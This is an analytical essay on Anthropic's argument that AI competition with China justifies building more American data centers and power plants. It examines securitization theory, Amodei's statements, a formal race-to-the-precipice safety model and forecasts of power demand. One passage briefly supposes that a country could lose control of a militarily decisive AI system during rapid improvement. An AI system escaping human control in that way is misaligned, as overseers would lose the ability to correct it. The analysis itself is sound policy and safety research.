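# Anthropic's China argument for building American AI data centers and power plants

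## What Anthropic asks for, and what a national-security argument does

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, led the work on GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. Since 2025, Anthropic has pressed the US government to help it and its competitors get much more computing power and the electricity to run it, arguing that democracies must stay ahead of China. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), the fullest statement of this request, calls building in the US "a national security and economic imperative" and estimates the need at 50 gigawatts or more by 2028.

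Anthropic also needs the computing in that request for its own business. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* put the company's annualized recurring revenue (current subscriptions and contracts, projected over a year) at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July, the month of the request. Every customer request to Claude uses computing time, so such rapid growth soon leads to a shortage of chips and of buildings with enough power. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Anthropic, which was founded out of worry about AI, is therefore telling the government that the nation needs much more of it, and the company would be among the first to use whatever the government helped build.

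The idea that nations, above all the United States and China, are in an AI race that one side must win is older than Anthropic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Many people describe AI as a race, but they disagree about what follows from that. Big Technology described critics who saw Amodei as a "doomer" trying to slow AI progress and shut out competitors. When he asked the industry in the autumn of 2026 to slow down, opponents answered that China would win.

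### Computing and electricity

In the AI industry, "compute" means chips and the time they spend calculating. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by having it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every fragment of text, so a model with twice the parameters, trained on twice the text, takes four times the compute.

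Developers keep paying for larger training runs because the improvements have been regular. Prediction errors have fallen along a fairly smooth curve as compute has grown, and useful skills have tended to improve as errors fell. Anthropic cites public data and its own internal research for the view that capabilities still "grow predictably" with compute and energy. Companies can use this pattern to estimate how much a larger run is likely to improve a model, but it can't be used to determine how large a run a country needs.

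Inference means running a finished model for its users. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but the total grows with the number of customers. Developers train the largest models mostly at single sites, where they can link enormous numbers of chips, so they need the electricity in one place. They can spread inference over many smaller data centers, preferably near users, to shorten the wait for a reply.

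Power companies and data-center builders measure capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts. Capacity is the most power a plant can supply or a data center can draw at one moment. Anthropic describes 20 to 25 gigawatts as roughly twice New York City's peak demand. By that comparison, the 5-gigawatt data center that Anthropic expects to need for a single training run in 2028 would draw a little under half of the city's peak demand.

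Other forecasters also expect very large power demands, though perhaps later. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that the power needed to train one of the most capable models more than doubles every year, and that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Halving that range twice, once for each year back to 2028, gives 1 to 4 gigawatts, somewhat below Anthropic's figure.

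A country's AI compute also includes much more than its leading labs use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced labs together, including Anthropic, probably used less than half. A figure for what "the U.S. AI sector" requires therefore covers a good deal of computing unrelated to training the next frontier model.

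### Permits, grid connections and chip controls

A large data center needs approval from several authorities before it can operate. Local and state governments decide what can be built on a piece of land, and environmental agencies at every level issue permits. When a federal agency has to approve something, such as a lease of federal land, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires it to study the environmental effects first. Zoning and NEPA reviews can both take years, but they also give neighbors and others the project would harm a chance to learn what a developer plans and object.

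The next step is interconnection, in which a utility approves a power plant or data center and connects it to the grid. The applicant waits in a queue, the utility tests whether the grid would stay reliable, and someone builds the upgrades the tests show are needed. Anthropic says this usually takes four to six years for a new power plant and wants it cut to two or three for large training sites. Generating all the power on site would avoid much of the wait, but even the largest American nuclear plants produce only about 4 to 4.5 gigawatts.

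Waiving government reviews would remove only part of the delay, because workers and equipment are also scarce. Anthropic lists shortages of electricians and lead times of about three years for transformers and circuit breakers from domestic producers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes a similar supply problem with gas turbines, whose makers are wary of huge new orders after a decade of flat demand.

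Export controls are meant to limit China's AI capacity rather than add to America's. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licenses for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It has revised the rules several times, but sellers still need a license, which the government can refuse.

### What a security claim does

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for recasting an ordinary policy question as a matter of national survival. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treated the word "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action, as making a promise does. A state official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver saw that people in power can easily use this right to serve their own interests.

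Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), turned the idea into a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary politics. In securitization, a speaker declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures to defend it. In *Build AI in America*, the speaker is a company, Anthropic. The threatened object is American leadership in AI, and with it the military advantage of democratic countries. China is the rival. The audience is mainly the executive branch, which Anthropic believes could carry out most of the proposals without new laws. The measures range from quicker paperwork to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make private firms put defense needs first. Anthropic wants the president to consider using the act to make utilities connect training sites, but only if there is no other way.

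Most of that list, such as extra permitting staff, is fairly ordinary policy. But an order to a utility under a defense statute comes close to an emergency measure.

Anthropic can't order anyone to act, so its argument depends on its audience. Buzan and his co-authors held that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such." *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey article, quotes this line and reports that many scholars have found it vague. Some researchers treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. Audiences can also disagree with each other. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but still won the vote in Parliament, so he had the formal mandate without the moral support. Rita Floyd, who works on the ethics of security policy, draws a similar distinction in E-International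 Relations' *Interview* with her. In a "rhetorical" securitization, people state a threat and others go along with it, while in a full one somebody with power also behaves differently. By that standard, a signed order would count for more than a warm reception in Washington.

People can describe AI as dangerous in two different ways. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzed 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Some named an adversary and called for urgent, exceptional action. Others, including much of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, described risks that regulators should monitor and reduce. The paper also found a tension between treating AI as a matter of national security and treating it as a danger to all of humanity, since rivalry between states can wreck the cooperation that a common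 danger calls for. Anthropic describes AI in both ways, which accounts for much of the difficulty in judging its China argument.

Pointing out that Anthropic uses a security frame does not refute its argument, because the threat may be real. A government that closes schools during a lethal epidemic is securitizing the epidemic, and may be right to. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a successful securitization shows that a portrayal persuaded people, not whether it is true. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, goes further and argues that only a real threat can justify breaking the normal rules. She adds that the speaker must sincerely intend to protect the thing named, the expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the measure must have better prospects than less harmful alternatives. She wrote these tests for harsher measures than a fast-tracked permit, so they cannot settle Anthropic's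 case, but they do show what to examine in it.

### Three questions to put to the evidence

The first question, about what is under threat, is whether people who use the race frame present commercial demand as national need. It follows from Floyd's conditions, which are meant to catch what she calls "agent-benefiting" securitization, in which the speaker is the one who gains. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a national lead may simply require commercial growth, since American companies build most of the best models and customers pay for them. The answer is yes if the quantities requested come from forecasts of industry growth and nobody has worked out separately what defense, or a lead over China, would take.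 It is no if somebody has derived the figure from the security aim. If a company kept making the argument when doing so cost it money, that would also be evidence for no.

The second question is whether officials exempt AI projects from ordinary review because AI is framed as a race with China. The answer is yes only if a rule, order or contract spares AI facilities a review that a comparable factory would still face, with China or national security as the stated reason. General reforms that speed up every kind of project do not count, and neither do proposals that agencies ignored. The fact that a measure followed Anthropic's report does not prove that the report influenced it. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), from the last weeks of the Biden administration, recommended faster data-center permits to strengthen the American competitive lead six months before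 Anthropic published its report.

The third question is whether the race frame weakens safety scrutiny. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* recounts how opponents of a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill used the arms-race argument against them, before the industry's allies used it to argue for subsidies and investment. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) grants that AI raises real security problems but rejects three assumptions that he thinks underlie the case for dropping safety rules: that a technical lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation much, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He disputes the first by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which by his account shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

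The China argument has worked against safety rules if lawmakers or officials dropped or refused one and gave China as the reason, but not if safety rules passed despite the argument. A bill that failed for some other reason is not evidence either way. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress did not enact the ban. Even if Anthropic doesn't make this argument, others can. Once an audience accepts that the country is in a race it must win, anyone can use that premise, including people who want to remove safety rules.

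### Denying chips and building at home

Anthropic supports both using export controls to deny China advanced chips and building more data centers and power plants in the United States. Arguments for the two policies rely on describing AI development as a race with China.

Export controls and domestic construction can have the same effect on America's lead in computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have 10 units of compute and Chinese developers have 5, a ratio of two to one. Controls that hold the Chinese total to 4 would raise the ratio to 2.5, as would construction that lifts the American total to 12.5. But only construction requires land, permits and power lines, and leaves American labs with more capacity to sell. Denying chips to China can serve security without enlarging any American lab, and the direct cost falls on the chipmakers that lose the sales.

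Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls. Controls that hold back Chinese developers hold back its competitors, and in a shortage some of the chips that China cannot buy may go to American customers. But this benefit is indirect, whereas a faster data center permit directly benefits whoever wants to build or rent the data center.

Restricting China's access to chips will not give American data centers more power. Anthropic warns that if the next generation of models needs sites that no American grid can supply, developers would build abroad. That argument is about where American companies put their machines, and it would need an answer even if China had no AI industry. Chip controls and measures to speed up American construction therefore need separate evidence. A member of Congress could believe everything Anthropic says about China, vote for tighter chip controls, and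 still insist that a data center go through the same environmental review as a steel mill.

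## 2023 to early 2025: the argument that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic first set out its views at length in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It did not mention China, and it was more worried about AI moving too fast than too slowly. It warned that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" in which corporations or nations deploy AI systems they have no good reason to trust, and wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries rather than years. It generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field, and it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic built large models anyway because it thought many safety problems would appear only in them. By that reasoning, it had to stay near the front of the field regardless of what China did.

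Four months later, Amodei (2023) brought rival nations into the argument in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee. He gave three reasons for building AI despite his worries about it. One was that if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values," though he named no country. He wanted Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, and to make new models pass safety tests before release, but he did not ask for data centers or power plants. He said strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome."

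Amodei proposed a full strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poor countries. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance too. He therefore argued that democracies should form an "entente," a term from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a research organization that works on defense policy. The coalition would seek a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. The best result would be an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthropic had treated speed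 mainly as a danger in 2023, but the entente would rely partly on speed to protect democracies.

On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei made the case in the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States and wrote mostly about chip controls. They wanted to stop Chinese shell companies from setting up data centers in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wrote very little about building at home, but said that the faster data-center construction, better energy infrastructure and less regulation Trump had campaigned on "would be welcome steps." They also wanted the government to assess the security threats from AI systems and to use AI in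 its own agencies and in defense, which would make the government a larger customer for companies like Anthropic.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, and the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.

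By March 2025 Amodei was also using China as a reason to build power supply. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he described the proposals Anthropic had recently sent to the White House (transcribed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He put export controls, government testing of models and protection against espionage under security, and energy, medicine and the economy under opportunity. But the reason he gave for the energy proposal was staying ahead of China, which required data centers. He wanted them in the United States or allied countries, because a country with divided loyalties could keep one for itself. He estimated that the industry would probably need about 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027 to run the AI he expected, but gave no separate figure for staying ahead of China. When the investor Esther Dyson suggested that data centers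 were draining resources from everything else, he agreed that their energy use could make environmental problems worse, and hoped that AI would solve more of them than it caused.

### The argument in five steps

Amodei never laid the case out as a formal argument, but together these texts contain one.

1. *Powerful AI is near.* By powerful AI he means something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. At the CFR he was 70 or 80 percent confident that it would come within about four years. A short wait makes chip controls more attractive, because he expects China to catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years and the controls only have to work until then. It also makes a slow permit more costly.

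2. *It gives decisive power.* Whoever dominates AI will, he says, have military and economic dominance everywhere. AI can also help to build better AI, so a short lead might turn into a lasting one. This supports chip controls and building at home equally, and the growth of any American lab.

3. *An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one.* Amodei described DeepSeek's staff as curious researchers who want to make useful technology, but they answer to a government that has violated human rights and would be freer to do so if it matched the United States in AI. This is a reason to deny China chips and to keep large data centers out of unreliable countries. It doesn't show how many data centers the United States needs.

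4. *Compute decides who leads.* DeepSeek's low costs seemed to refute this, so Amodei gave an illustration. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A discovery that halves costs brings the 40 percent model down to $5 million, but a lab that still has $10 million can now train something better. More chips therefore help at every level of efficiency. This supports both chip controls and building at home.

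5. *So democracies need more compute.* This is the step that supports building at home, and with it the growth of companies that will use the new capacity, including Anthropic.

The last step also depends on American companies running short of compute unless the government helps them. In January 2025 Amodei seemed to believe nearly the opposite. He wrote that several American companies "will definitely have the required millions of chips" and that the open question was whether China would. In March he was asking for 50 gigawatts. The two positions could be consistent, since a company can own chips and lack the electricity to run them, but the request for power must be supported by evidence about American power supply rather than about China.

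The China argument is also not a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic justifies that preference with its older safety argument, that a developer that takes the dangers seriously should be working with the most capable models. Someone who rejects that claim could accept all five steps of the China argument and still want the new computing power to go to another American lab or to the government.

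### A lead as time for safety

Anthropic had warned about AI races in 2023, so it had to explain why it now wanted to win one. Amodei argued that a lead gives the leader time to spend on safety. He had already made a similar argument to the Senate, saying that protecting the supply chain would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

He explained the idea more fully in February 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He argued that if the United States and China are evenly matched, neither can safely slow down, because each has to fear that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan "may be futile."

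In the same interview, he compared two ways a country can gain a lead, by speeding itself up or by holding its rival back. He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but said that the more a country relies on it, "the less time you have to be careful." By his own reasoning, export controls on chips give a country more time to be careful than faster data center construction does, because they widen its lead without speeding it up. Anthropic could reply that it would use some of the extra compute for safety research, though data center permits don't require this.

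Amodei also conceded a point to opponents of American safety bills, who had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He called that argument "absolutely correct," and took it to mean that the country needed export controls to make room for safety rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had used the same worry to argue against safety regulation. Transformer quotes an essay in which he called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

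The American lead also has to be long enough to leave time for safety work. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones. If the lead is near the low end of that estimate, six months of extra safety work would use it up.

### When a lead buys caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied this problem mathematically in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows developers down, so a developer's progress is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the most progress wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the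 winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two developers who know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *L*, its safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to choose a safety level just under *s* − *L*, and that is also roughly what it can expect from winning. Overtaking pays if *s* − *L* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* being greater than *L*/*e*. The leader can therefore be as safe as

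*s* = *L* / *e*

(up to a maximum of 1) before the follower has a reason to cut corners and pass it.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Amodei hopes for this outcome. But if the effort to gain the lead also frightens the follower and raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety is 0.4 again and the chance of disaster is back at 60 percent. A longer lead makes the race safer only if it grows proportionally more than enmity does.

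In the original model, a developer gains nothing from a wider margin of victory, so the leader spends its whole advantage on safety. The entente strategy, however, aims for "robust military superiority," which requires more than a narrow win. If the model is extended to include a leader that insists on finishing 0.3 ahead, with enmity still at 1 and the lead at 0.4, that leader has only 0.1 left for safety, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A leader that had half the advantage but only wanted to win would spend 0.2 on safety, making disaster less likely. In Amodei's example, the United States spends six months of a two-year lead on safety and keeps the other eighteen.

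A leader's safety level also depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which may not be Chinese. Suppose an American lab is 0.4 ahead of its Chinese competitor but only 0.05 ahead of another American lab, with enmity at 0.5 between all of them. It can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1, compared with 0.8 if the Chinese lab were its only rival. Anthropic has been in a somewhat similar position. Amodei told the CFR audience that the company delayed the first Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, and OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Export controls and new American data centers do little to change the gap between two American labs that can buy the same chips.

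Amodei's solution for American companies is legislation, because Congress can bind all of them at once, he told ChinaTalk, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. On that view, a national lead creates slack only if the government passes rules that make companies use it. He did not say in the interview who would decide when to use the six months, or how anyone would check that a company had done so.

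The model is very simple. It has a single finish line, and every gain in safety reduces speed, although in practice some safety work makes a product more useful and so helps the company that does it. But the model makes clear that anyone defending the pursuit of a lead has to show that the lead is over the nearest rival, that winning it does not raise enmity too much, and that the leader will give up some of it for safety.

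### Criticism of the race frame

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in their 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talking about a race is risky even if there isn't one, because it can make cutting corners on safety and governance look necessary and can start a real race. In the terms of the model above, such talk raises enmity. The paper suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

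Amodei would reply that the rivalry does not depend on how people talk about it. Two governments with a long history of hostility can see how much military and economic value AI has, and he told ChinaTalk that by default they will race to build it. Some evidence from the American side supports this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials came back to beating China. But this is evidence of what Washington believed, and years of talk about a race could have helped produce that belief.

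Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts the case, and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. The race to human-level AI that does exist, on this account, is mostly among American companies. (Transformer's history of the race story draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it should not count as independent support.)

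The charge of self-interest fits some parts of Anthropic's record better than others. Amodei was warning about adversaries in July 2023, long before the company asked for gigawatts of electricity, and for most of the next two years he used the warning mainly to argue for export controls. He did not invent the argument about China to get electricity, but he later reused it to support that request.

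The entente also drew criticism from people who accept that AI could decide the balance of power. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied to Amodei in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. Katzke and Futerman (2024) gave a detailed argument for a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the racers' two main assumptions: that the first country to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is a terrible idea.

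Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve military power very fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate. But a government that saw a rival approaching such an advantage would, they argue, have good reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centers and chip factories. They cite Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the sort of language that would give China and Russia cause for alarm.

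Even if the leading country gets through that period without a war, it will have a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and that would threaten the country itself if it lost control of the system. In theory, the risk of losing control is highest during the same very rapid improvement that makes the advantage decisive. If the country keeps control, whoever commands the system will have enormous power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain, so a democracy that wins the race might not remain a democracy.

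The central disagreement with Amodei is over what each country would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint fail. In what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. Verification could solve a trust dilemma, because a government that can see its rival holding back has no reason to keep racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

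Amodei talks as if the situation were closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He told ChinaTalk that without very strong evidence of danger, it would be rational for both sides to keep going. He supported talks with China but understood that the Chinese side had shown little interest, and he thought an agreement might make things 10 percent safer. He said a convincing demonstration of danger could change this, and told people who want a pause that producing such a demonstration should be their "number one task." So he and his critics agree that governments would stop if they were sure enough that racing could destroy them, but disagree about how sure governments are or could soon become.

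Verification looks like the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Anthropic, however, expects powerful AI to come from larger versions of the models it sells, trained on the same kind of chips that serve its customers. If that is right, an inspector could count chips and measure electricity but would struggle to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one. Their argument about war, though, is hard for Amodei to answer as long as he claims that AI dominance brings military dominance everywhere. He could claim only that a lead would be useful, but that would weaken his case for hurrying.

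### Whether China is running the same race

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. They put particular emphasis on robots and other physical machines. Chinese labs also work hard on efficiency, and many release their models for anyone to download, which has made the models popular abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

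Some of Chan's testimony supports the other side. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defense and attack, and could use systems well short of AGI. Chan compares Beijing's chip program, which is largely a response to American controls, to a Manhattan Project. He also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of compute and capital. A country that cannot get enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on efficient ones, and might choose differently if it could buy millions of chips.

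This last point supports much of Amodei's case for export controls, which depends more on what China could do with the chips than on what its leaders now say they want. It gives less support to the case for building quickly at home. If Beijing is mainly trying to put AI into factories, a year's delay to an American data center is less likely to let China reach powerful AI first. American companies might still lose sales and American industry might weaken, but those are ordinary economic losses, which governments routinely weigh against environmental and local objections.

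Chan wants faster permits, more resources for approving grid connections, and a better supply of transformers. He calls energy the first gap in the American AI industry, a view he reaches without assuming that China is racing to AGI.

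## March to July 2025: the request for 50 gigawatts

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals on March 6 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. The ten-page letter covered six areas. Anthropic put three under national security: government testing of AI models, export controls, and better protection of AI labs against theft. It put the other three under prosperity: energy, the government's own use of AI, and data on how AI affects the economy.

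In its energy proposal, Anthropic forecast that training a single frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027. It expected several American companies to each want that much, plus more to serve their customers. It therefore suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. Under the proposal, federal agencies would speed up permits and approvals for power lines, work with states and cities to lighten their requirements, and look for government property where power plants and data centers could share a site.

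Anthropic did not mention China in that part of the letter. It warned that developers who could not get enough power at home might postpone research or move abroad. Some authoritarian governments were already trying to attract American AI companies with cheap energy, and the articles Anthropic cited on this were about the Middle East. If a company trained or stored its models in such a country, its government might steal them, or disrupt the site to put pressure on the company.

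Anthropic's security proposals were more detailed. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that tested models, and to develop thorough tests for national security risks. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons even when they were plainly malicious. It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. It also asked for a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market, and for security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models.

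None of Anthropic's six requests depended on another, so the administration could approve the power plants and ignore the testing. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, summed up the energy request with a Trump-style slogan, "build, baby, build." She also noted that a testing rule would change little for Anthropic, which had already let the American and British governments test one of its models.

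### The summit and the July report

In mid-July Amodei joined President Trump at a summit on energy and innovation at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Anthropic said that day that energy was "central to winning the AI race," and that the country controlling the energy for frontier AI would shape innovation, economic competitiveness and democratic values. The company had treated energy as a matter of prosperity in March, but now described power supply as something that could decide the race. It also gave the university $2 million, half for research on using AI to manage the grid and half for a program that teaches cybersecurity to schoolchildren.

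*Build AI in America* followed on July 21. It dealt only with energy and construction, one of the six areas in the March letter, and unlike the letter, it compared the United States with China. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, although those totals cover power for all uses, not just AI.

The forecast had changed as well. Anthropic now expected to use 2 gigawatts for one training run in 2027 and 5 gigawatts in 2028, which put the 5-gigawatt run a year later than before. The 50 gigawatts had also moved from 2027 to 2028, and they were now the industry's total capacity instead of an addition to it. Changing from an addition to a total made little difference. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, put American AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts that summer,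 so a total of 50 would have meant adding about 45.

The delay matters more. If four or five companies each used 2 gigawatts to train a model in 2027 and another 2 to serve customers, they would need 16 to 20 gigawatts. If the government had adopted the March target, it would have tried to supply more than twice that amount. The March figure was for frontier models in general and the July figure was for Anthropic's own, so some of the difference might reflect a competitor's plans. Anthropic did not discuss the change in its July report.

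### How Anthropic reached 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's calculation has three inputs. Written as a formula, it is

total power = number of companies × power per training run × (1 + ratio of inference to training)

Anthropic expected "a handful" of American companies to be training frontier models in 2028, at about 5 gigawatts each. Its total for training, 20 to 25 gigawatts, implies four or five companies. It expected inference to take roughly as much power as training, or more. If inference takes the same amount, five companies need 50 gigawatts in total and four need 40. Anthropic's total of "at least 50" therefore requires either five companies or a larger share for inference.

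The estimate multiplies its inputs, so a mistake in any of them changes the total. Five companies would need 75 gigawatts if inference took twice as much power as training, or 20 gigawatts if a training run took 2 gigawatts instead of 5.

Other forecasters expected smaller training runs in 2028. EPRI projected 1 to 2 gigawatts that year and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. RAND, quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, projected up to 1 gigawatt at a single site in 2028 and 8 gigawatts in 2030. Anthropic knows its own plans better than outsiders do, but its total depends on 5-gigawatt runs arriving in 2028, and it wrote that leading developers and other experts expected them between 2028 and 2030.

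Anthropic also compared its total with forecasts for the whole industry, which had risen quickly. In 2023 Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, expected AI data centers to need 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide in 2028. A year later the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 80 gigawatts, 56 of them in the United States, excluding power for cooling. RAND expected 117 worldwide. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center electricity use, and half of RAND's total would be about 58 gigawatts. These forecasts are better evidence for a total of around 50 gigawatts than the other evidence is for a 5-gigawatt training run.

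The last forecast Anthropic cited came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, and is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave it as 74 to 132 gigawatts for all American data centers in 2028. Berkeley Lab (2025) mainly forecast annual energy use, which it expected to rise from 176 terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours) in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028. Dividing the 2028 range by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 37 to 66 gigawatts. The range Anthropic cited is for capacity and is twice as high, which implies that data centers use on average only half the power they can draw.

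AI data centers probably use more of their capacity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that AI chips cost far more than the electricity they consume, so their owners want to keep them busy around the clock. If data centers averaged 80 percent of their capacity, the lab's energy forecast would require 46 to 83 gigawatts, part of which would go to ordinary computing. Smith (2025) warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation of the lab's findings, that such conversions from energy to power "can be tricky" and that the forecasts themselves were very uncertain.

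More recent forecasts make Anthropic's total look less high than it did in 2025. In 2026, SemiAnalysis expected American data centers to add 21 gigawatts that year, and annual additions to reach 84 gigawatts by 2030. If AI uses most of that new capacity, 50 gigawatts in 2028 is quite plausible.

### From a forecast to a national need

In the summary of its July report, Anthropic forecast that "the U.S. AI sector" was on track to require 50 gigawatts. On the next page, it wrote that the United States would require 50 gigawatts "to sustain its AI leadership," which is a claim about what the country needs.

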